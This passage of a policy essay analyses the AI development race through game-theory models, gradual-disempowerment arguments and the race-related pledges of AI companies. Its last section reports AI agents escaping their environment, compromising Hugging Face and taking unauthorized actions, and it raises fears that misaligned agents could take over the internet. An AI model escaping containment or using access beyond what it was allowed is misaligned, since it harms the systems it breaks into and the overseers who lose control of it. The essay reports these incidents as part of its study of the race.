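The small number of developers is probably the most hopeful difference. In Barrett's models, three countries can discipline one another in circumstances where 100 can't. Having fewer competitors may also make the race safer. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm spends a smaller share of its resources on safety as more firms enter. But companies as well as governments have to cooperate. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks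 this could make a slowdown harder to achieve than the Cold War nuclear treaties.

The group may not stay small, either. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its secrecy. Ord argues that even with that level of security, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would remain close behind. According to Stafford and colleagues, whose model of technology races is also in the review, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. A small lead gives the front runner little time to spend on safety.

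There may also be very little time to negotiate. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and industrial countries took another nine to phase the chemicals out. Josephine Schwab, who works on climate and international governance, warns that AI could compress decades of risk into a few rounds of training (Schwab, *Governing the Unprecedented*). One advantage of a short timescale is that people who make sacrifices for caution about AI may live to benefit from it, whereas much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people who haven't been born yet.

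Dasdan points to another difference, the lack of substitutes. Chemical companies could stop selling CFCs and sell other refrigerants instead. A developer that gives up its most capable model has no safer product that does everything the model could, unless safety research produces one.

### Handing over control a little at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a different worry about the spread of AI in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system suddenly seizing power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of the work and the thinking, that need shrinks, and voting and consumer choice may become less effective too.

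Losses in one area can cause losses in another. For instance, if a few companies earn most of a country's income with hardly any employees, the government will depend on them for most of its revenue. It may then pay more attention to them than to voters and pass laws that let them replace people even faster.

Nobody has to intend this result. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so a company that replaces 350 of them with AI affects one job in ten million. The company keeps the savings, and if it doesn't automate, it may lose business to competitors that do. This closely resembles a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many slight harms add up to devastation. Bostrom measures devastation by deaths and lost GDP, though, and people could lose control of an economy that was growing quickly. The process would meet his definition only if it eventually led to mass death or economic collapse.

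A critic writing in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone could lose power in this way unless AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals people didn't want. People might stop earning wages, but some would still own shares and other property, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The critic expects that the people who run the leading companies and states could coordinate to stop it, because there are only dozens of them and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of the danger.

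The critic therefore thinks that a few people would probably end up with enormous power instead. The critic estimates that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though AI is well aligned. The critic also argues that a gradual change would give people time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

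This objection narrows the danger but doesn't remove it. Almost everyone would still lose their influence if a few people held all the power. Property is only as secure as the government that protects it, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might protect them less. Even those at the top could lose their authority while keeping their titles. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends the money. However, it took civil wars and revolutions to strip kings of their power, which suggests that people would resist losing theirs.

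Jedlička's central criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In their account, he argues, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. Workers who lose their jobs can strike, vote or refuse to use AI. It is unclear how effective they would be, since a strike has less force when the employer no longer needs the strikers.

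Governments also have better tools for this problem than for the race. A state can tax or regulate the companies within its borders, just as it can charge them for pollution. The problem is harder to solve between countries, because a country that keeps people in jobs AI could do more cheaply may fall behind one that doesn't.

### What writers take from climate history

Several writers use climate policy as a guide to AI, but their comparisons often fit the spread of AI better than the race. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) emphasizes that AI and climate change both involve interconnected systems that nobody fully controls. In its example, deepfake pornography, attempts at regulation began years after the problem appeared, varied from state to state, and were too rigid to cover the misuses that had emerged by then. Resources' *Four Lessons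 from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares policies for sharing the benefits of AI with policies that protect communities from climate change and the shift to clean energy.

Tech Policy Press' *After Paris, What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* compares international AI summits with the climate conferences, and notes that decades of meetings led to a Kyoto Protocol that failed to stem global emissions. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more hopeful about legally binding treaties, and points out that many scholars praise the Paris Agreement for letting countries choose their own targets. That approach would work badly in a race, because a developer that promises to slow down only slightly may overtake those that promise more, whereas a country with a weak climate pledge still does its neighbours a little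 good.

Schwab draws a lesson about precaution from the ozone treaty, writing that governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol within two years of scientists accepting the evidence of ozone depletion. The cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute when they signed it, which makes the treaty an even better example of acting early. But limiting CFCs was worth much more to the United States than it cost, and few governments think the same is true of slowing AI.

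The advice also conflicts on how fast to move. The blog post *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends building organizations and relationships over the long term, and warns against panic. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate communicator, cautions that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn from their mistakes. Patience makes sense for problems that will last decades, such as the effect of AI on jobs, but it is less useful if the race produces a dangerous model within a few years.

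Hatz observes that we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, and the same is true of climate policy.

### The case against slowing down

All this assumes that a slower race would be better, which many people dispute. Political leaders often reply that if they slow down, a worse actor will win. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes the prize as a strategic advantage that rivals could not match, and says opponents of a slowdown often cite it. According to Huamani and Chan, the White House has supported rapid progress to keep its edge over China.

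This can be a sound reason not to slow down alone. Suppose a careful developer has an 80 percent chance of building the most powerful AI first, and a careless rival has a 20 percent chance. The risk of disaster is 5 percent if the careful developer wins and 10 percent if the rival wins, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percent. Slowing down might cut the careful developer's own risk to 2 percent but also cut its chance of winning to 50 percent. The overall risk would then be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10, which is still 6 percent.

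An agreement that slowed both developers could avoid this trade-off, provided each could check that the other was complying. The argument is also weaker if the main danger is that nobody will be able to control AI, because the winner's intentions would then matter much less than if the main danger were misuse by a hostile government. And since each side can regard the other as the worse actor, the argument can persuade both to race.

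Other people think that faster AI development would be better for the world even if no developer had a rival. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. But if that year's delay lowered the risk of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people by 0.075 percentage points, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused. Even if AI would prevent all 60 million deaths, the delay would only need to lower the risk by 0.75 points to break even.

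The case for speed is therefore strongest if an extra year would do very little for safety, or if waiting is itself dangerous. Tabarrok's argument about antidotes supports the second possibility, since AI might help develop vaccines before someone releases an engineered virus. A pause could also let unused chips pile up, causing a sudden jump in progress when it ended. Bostrom thinks a complete halt to technological development would be an existential catastrophe, though slowing one technology for a few years is a much smaller step. Nobody has reliable figures for how much an extra year would improve safety. Developers who expect little improvement may race because they think it is right, rather than because they fear free riders.

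A third group objects to calling the competition a race. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses, but accept that there could be an arms race in its military applications. Calling the competition a race could also help to start one. Jedlička discusses self-fulfilling prophecies, such as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Likewise, a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may speed up, which gives the rival a reason to race.

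Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Bostrom notes that many scientists justified joining the Manhattan Project by the danger that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany turned out to be far from building one, and the scientists continued after its defeat. But better information about Germany would not have removed every reason to build the bomb. AI companies would likewise still have reasons to race if people used more careful language, because they also compete for customers and investors.

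But competition doesn't have to be reckless. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that the AI industry could measure success as airlines do, by punctuality and time since the last crash. Airlines compete on price, but regulators can ground their planes, and investigators study each crash to prevent similar ones. No regulator has comparable power over every frontier developer, and the worst AI accident might kill everyone who could investigate it.

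## When would competing developers choose to slow down?

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to work out when competing AI developers would slow down without a regulator forcing them to. In some models, a great enough danger makes restraint each developer's best choice, but in others even the threat of extinction does not.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that its AI works as intended and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

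A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose *n* teams all choose the same safety level, *s*, and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal:

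*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, the safety level and the risk of disaster are both 0.5. Both teams would do better with complete safety, because each would still win half the time and its average payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But if both chose complete safety, either could gain by choosing less.

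The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 1, using the formulas for different levels of knowledge.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them, and it is always lowest when teams don't know how capable any team is. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. If enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.2 above the runner-up's, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

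Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when μ is large (skill matters much more than cutting corners) and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, splitting the industry among more competitors reduces safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

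Two assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice* give the teams little reason for restraint. The teams choose their safety levels only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. The paper also assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy, which is hard to believe if the disaster would kill everyone.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust game?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each developer's best choice whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The 100-country example has this structure. In a trust game, also known as a stag hunt, each developer does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, and both prefer to pause together.

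The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) shows how a rising risk of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. Suppose each developer values winning at 1, losing at −1 and a disaster at −9. If both developers build the AI, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows one developer's average payoff.

| | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
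| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Its rival builds alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At a 5 percent risk, a developer does better by building whether or not its rival builds. At 20 percent, a developer that trusts its rival to pause gets 0 by pausing and −1 by building, so it pauses. If it expects the rival to build, it does better by building.

The switch comes when building alone is worth 0. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens when the risk of disaster is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The switching point is 1 percent if a disaster is 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if it is equally bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the switching point, because a developer whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing. It matters only when developers don't trust each other to pause.

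A reader replied that winning might be worth much more to the people in charge than the post assumes, because advanced AI could save them from dying of old age. They would then accept more risk to win.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes the race as a trust problem, but between states. A government might race because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that its rivals are rational and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same beliefs imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and the erosion of liberal democracy.

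### Racing and pacing with a moving safety threshold

Real developers can watch one another and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible). There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below a threshold, which progress in safety raises at a constant speed, *g*, that is less than 1. Above the threshold, disaster strikes at a rate called the hazard, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

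Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 10 percent a year, while a rival's lowers them by 6 percent a year. Firms discount future profits at 8 percent a year, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold, each earning 1 a year.

If both firms pace, they move at half speed. Their profits grow by 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.02 a year and there is no danger, so each firm's future profits are worth

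1/(0.08 − 0.02) = 16.7.

If both race, their profits grow by 0.04 a year until disaster strikes. With a hazard of λ, future profits are worth

1/(0.08 − 0.04 + λ).

Pacing together is better than racing together once λ exceeds 0.02, or roughly a 2 percent chance of disaster a year.

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 20.0 | Racing only |
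| 0.03 | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 16.7 | 10.0 | Pacing only |

Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 0.05, not 0.02. If one firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races, it could slow down to stay level with the threshold and avoid the danger for a while, but this would reduce its profit growth by (1 − 0.5) × 0.10 = 0.05 a year. The rival's progress would cost the leader the same amount either way, so the leader prefers to keep racing unless the hazard is greater than 0.05.

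The two cutoffs differ because a firm that speeds up alone adds 0.05 to its growth, but when both speed up, the rival's extra progress reduces that gain by 0.03. When the hazard is between 0.02 and 0.05, the firms are in a trust game. At a hazard of 0.03, both firms would rather pace, but they might race anyway, even though ten years of racing would carry a 26 percent chance of disaster.

When the yearly hazard of disaster is below 0.02, racing is more profitable for both firms, so neither wants an agreement to slow down. But they count only their own lost profits, and ten years of racing at a yearly hazard of 0.01 would still carry a nearly 10 percent chance of disaster. A government that counted the harm to everyone else might want to stop them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would also be easier to sustain if the firms themselves cared about that harm.

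### What keeps the firms pacing

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and then both pace again. If firms can see each other's progress immediately, neither can gain a lasting lead by speeding up. Racing only until the firms are level is a milder response than the Grim strategy from the theory of treaties, in which one violation ends cooperation for good. Fudenberg and Koh show that a threat to race forever could also sustain pacing in the middle range of hazards, but the firms would have the usual reason to forgive each other instead of carrying out the threat.

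Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.008 and 0.02. But faster safety research may not be enough by itself. When the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The choice also depends on how far the firms' models are already past the safety threshold. Pausing doesn't make existing models safe, so the danger continues until the threshold catches up. At a hazard of 0.03, two evenly matched firms would be willing to pause for up to about 3.4 years while that happens. If it would take longer, they would do better to keep racing. In this model, developers that delay pacing too long may lose their reason to do it.

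### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see it only at deployment. A firm that secretly raced for two years while its rival paced at half speed would gain a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress. The rival could then start racing, but it could not catch up while the first firm kept moving at full speed.

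The formula in the paper gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium. With the same numbers as before:

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.021 | 0.6 years |
| 0.025 | 2.9 years |
| 0.03 | 6.3 years |
| 0.04 | 16 years |
| 0.05 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy undermines pacing most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If the hazard is 0.021, hiding progress for eight months is enough to make pacing collapse. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

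These figures may be too optimistic, because they come from a model in which an AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed. In reality, a company could use a secret system to speed up its own research, which would make cheating more rewarding, and people could lose control of a system before its release.

Transparency makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model but more dangerous in Armstrong et al.'s *Racing to the Precipice*, because the models differ in what firms can do with the information. When firms can respond to a rival that speeds up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, speeding up is less attractive in the first place. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so a close contest tempts them to gamble.

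*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows that even then, more transparency can sometimes do harm. In its model, firms can stop but never restart, and they learn that a rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm also fears that its rival is irrational and will never stop. The firms could stop together at an agreed time, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows.

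If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But each firm is also more tempted to ignore the agreed time and wait until it sees the other stop. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together can still work if news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, because the technology is extremely dangerous. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, the firms always race until disaster strikes. Below about 0.6, a firm is willing to risk stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make a race more likely, even though a large improvement would help.

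### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make its development completely safe. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the state wins. Unlike Armstrong and his coauthors, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. They identify four possible "worlds".

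| World | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Each fears catastrophe enough to pause whatever the other does |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each will pause only if it expects the other to |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears falling behind more than it fears catastrophe |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford to be careful, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

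Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, its chance rises to 82 percent. The formulas in the paper imply that racing against a rival that pauses is worth the risk unless a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To pause while its rival races, a state would have to think a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Between these two thresholds, the states are in a trust game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does too.

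Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. They drop to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30 percent of what the winner gets. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because speeding up then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

A large gap between the states leads to Subversion. In one example, the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both paused. It would pause even if the laggard raced, since it would still have an 81 percent chance of winning and would take no risk itself. But racing while the leader paused would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent. The laggard would therefore race unless it thought a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will pause does not help here, because the leader's pause gives the laggard its chance.

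The model probably understates the downsides of pausing, because it assumes that if both states pause, one of them still wins eventually, with no risk and no loss from the delay. The 15 percent figure is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues made after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of extinction were often around 5 percent, while an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent.

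Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would move states towards a pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. But a poll in which 61 percent of Americans say AI threatens humanity doesn't show how governments weigh that threat against winning the race. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election may have reasons to race that the country as a whole doesn't share.

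### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first released December 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and the severity of a catastrophe does not affect when they deploy it.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 30 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each player 200. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore 0.15 × 200 = 30 for both. The player that deploys first can expect

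0.85 × 30 − 30 − 10 = −14.5,

and the player that comes second can expect −30. Both lose on average, but the first loses less, so each wants to be first.

The expected loss of 30 appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever AGI is worth more than 10/0.85, or about 11.8. But it is profitable in expectation only above 40/0.85, or about 47.1. Tan calls the range between these values, where players deploy at an expected loss, the suicide region. A worse catastrophe widens this region. If a catastrophe cost each player 400 instead of 200, the top of the region would rise to 82.4 while the bottom stayed at 11.8.

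The danger can even encourage deployment if each player thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only an 80 percent chance. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200, deploying first reduces the player's expected loss by 0.05 × 200 = 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing.

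Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would persuade anyone to slow down, because the winner would still take everything. In the example, sharing the prize by guaranteeing the second player about 43 percent of AGI's value would remove the suicide region. Making the first player post a deposit of 400, forfeited if it deployed without a safety certificate, would also remove it. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit that large, equal to twice the loss from global ruin, but thinks that a smaller one would still discourage early deployment.

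Those remedies need someone to enforce them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative. An intermediary would arrange cooperation between AI companies, charge them a fee and spend it on safety research. Kapelko shows that this could close the suicide region in time, but only if the research doesn't also speed up AI development much.

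### Why the models disagree

Tan's example leaves out the case where neither player deploys. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than −14.5 or −30. A player that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, and the example would become a trust game.

Tan deliberately leaves this out, arguing that once a race is under way, each player must assume the other will keep accelerating. Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the choice before the race begins. By Tan's account, they found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The danger cancels out of each player's decision only when somebody is going to deploy anyway, so Tan's result shows what happens without trust, not that trust is impossible.

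The models also differ on whether one careful player can make the world safer. In Tan's model, a player that waits only lets an equally dangerous rival go first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a careful state may still win with a safe AI. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down removes the danger until its rival catches up. Restraint would be more attractive still if a second dangerous AI added to the risk from the first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes, in a reply to a reader, that developers might then prefer to pause even if their rivals didn't.

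Finally, Tan assumes that a single deployment decides the race. So far, developers have released a long series of models and overtaken one another several times, which is closer to the race that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Tan's account would fit better if developers believed that the next release would be decisive. Tan expects monitoring to slow the race while AGI is still distant, but to speed it up once a lagging player sees that its rival is about to reach AGI.

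### Inputs that nobody can measure

Telling which of these situations developers are in requires knowing the hazard. Surveys collect researchers' estimates of the total chance of a catastrophe, but *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* requires a rate per year. The same total risk can be consistent with all three outcomes, depending on how many years it is spread over. Suppose the total risk from racing is 15 percent, as Roussel and colleagues assume. Spread evenly over ten years, that is a hazard of about 0.016, and the firms in the worked example would only race. Over five years it is about 0.033, and they might race or pace. Over two years it is about 0.081, and they would only pace.

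The safety threshold is also hard to find. The model measures safety and capability on the same scale, but no test can show how capable an AI system may become before existing safety methods stop working, or how fast that limit is rising. Tan acknowledges that nobody can observe how much harm a catastrophe would cause or how likely AGI is to be safe. Nobody has won the race yet, so the size and duration of the winner's advantage are also unknown.

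Developers and governments will act on their beliefs about these quantities, and those beliefs may differ widely. Two firms could face a hazard of 0.06 and still race if both believed it was 0.01. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change their behaviour even if the danger stayed the same.

The lag before rivals discover a new capability should be easier to measure, because each company knows when it trained a model and when it told anyone else. A company could also choose to tell others sooner.

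## What have developers and governments done about the race so far?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to publish policies for managing the most serious risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they would set themselves. The pledge made no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all written such an exception into their own policies.

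### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards were not ready. The table shows what each company has said it might do if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

| Policy | Response to a less careful rival |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Loosen its rules, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
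| Anthropic, October 2024 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", while admitting the danger and pressing the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Hold back some safeguards, because they do little good unless the whole industry adopts them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "we may adjust our requirements", after confirming and announcing that the risk has changed, and while staying more protective than the rival |
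| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue, unless it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant, in which case it would delay |

Anthropic has widened its exception each time. The 2026 version drops the general promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI has moved further than Anthropic. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

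In 2024 Anthropic justified its exception by saying that once a rival had gone ahead, its own model would add little to the risk. This is plausible for some dangers. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second model that gives them too changes little. But losing control of one model doesn't make people less likely to lose control of another. If each of two models has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), almost twice the risk from one.

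Conditional promises can support cooperation because, in a trust game, each developer wants a rival that will be careful as long as others are. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough, and it has a commercial reason to decide they aren't. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, but its standards could still fall to just above those of its least careful competitor.

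### The calls to slow down

According to a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic called earlier in 2026 for a global pause in frontier development, because AI systems might soon build their successors with little human help. The centre judged that the public and the industry responded less warmly than Anthropic had hoped.

The next call came on 28 July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a stop or a pause, and that they argued no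 company or country could slow development alone. By late September the statement had more than 1,300 signatures.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI endorsed the statement but wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

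Two companies soon slowed some of their work because OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions.

Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during security tests. The company said in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that it had paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features.

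Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the July statement for these pauses. The incidents are a simpler explanation. One popular commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a success for pacing but hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything.

Pressure grew in early September. State lawmakers responsible for three AI safety laws urged the companies in a letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

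On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

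1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unconditionally. According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would do the same with evaluators. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the same day that Musk agreed too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon added his support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. President Trump was less receptive and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times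 of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Developers have made the most progress on the first step. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These evaluators could make progress harder to hide, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but they can confirm a slowdown only if a company has decided to slow down.

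OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

On 29 September, while that pause was still in force, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)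 summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord might make development safer, but it did not meet the calls to slow it down.

### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. An agreement among AI companies to delay new models could resemble an agreement among oil companies to pump less oil. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

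On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, so similar public statements may not be enough. Altman did promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, but not on speed.

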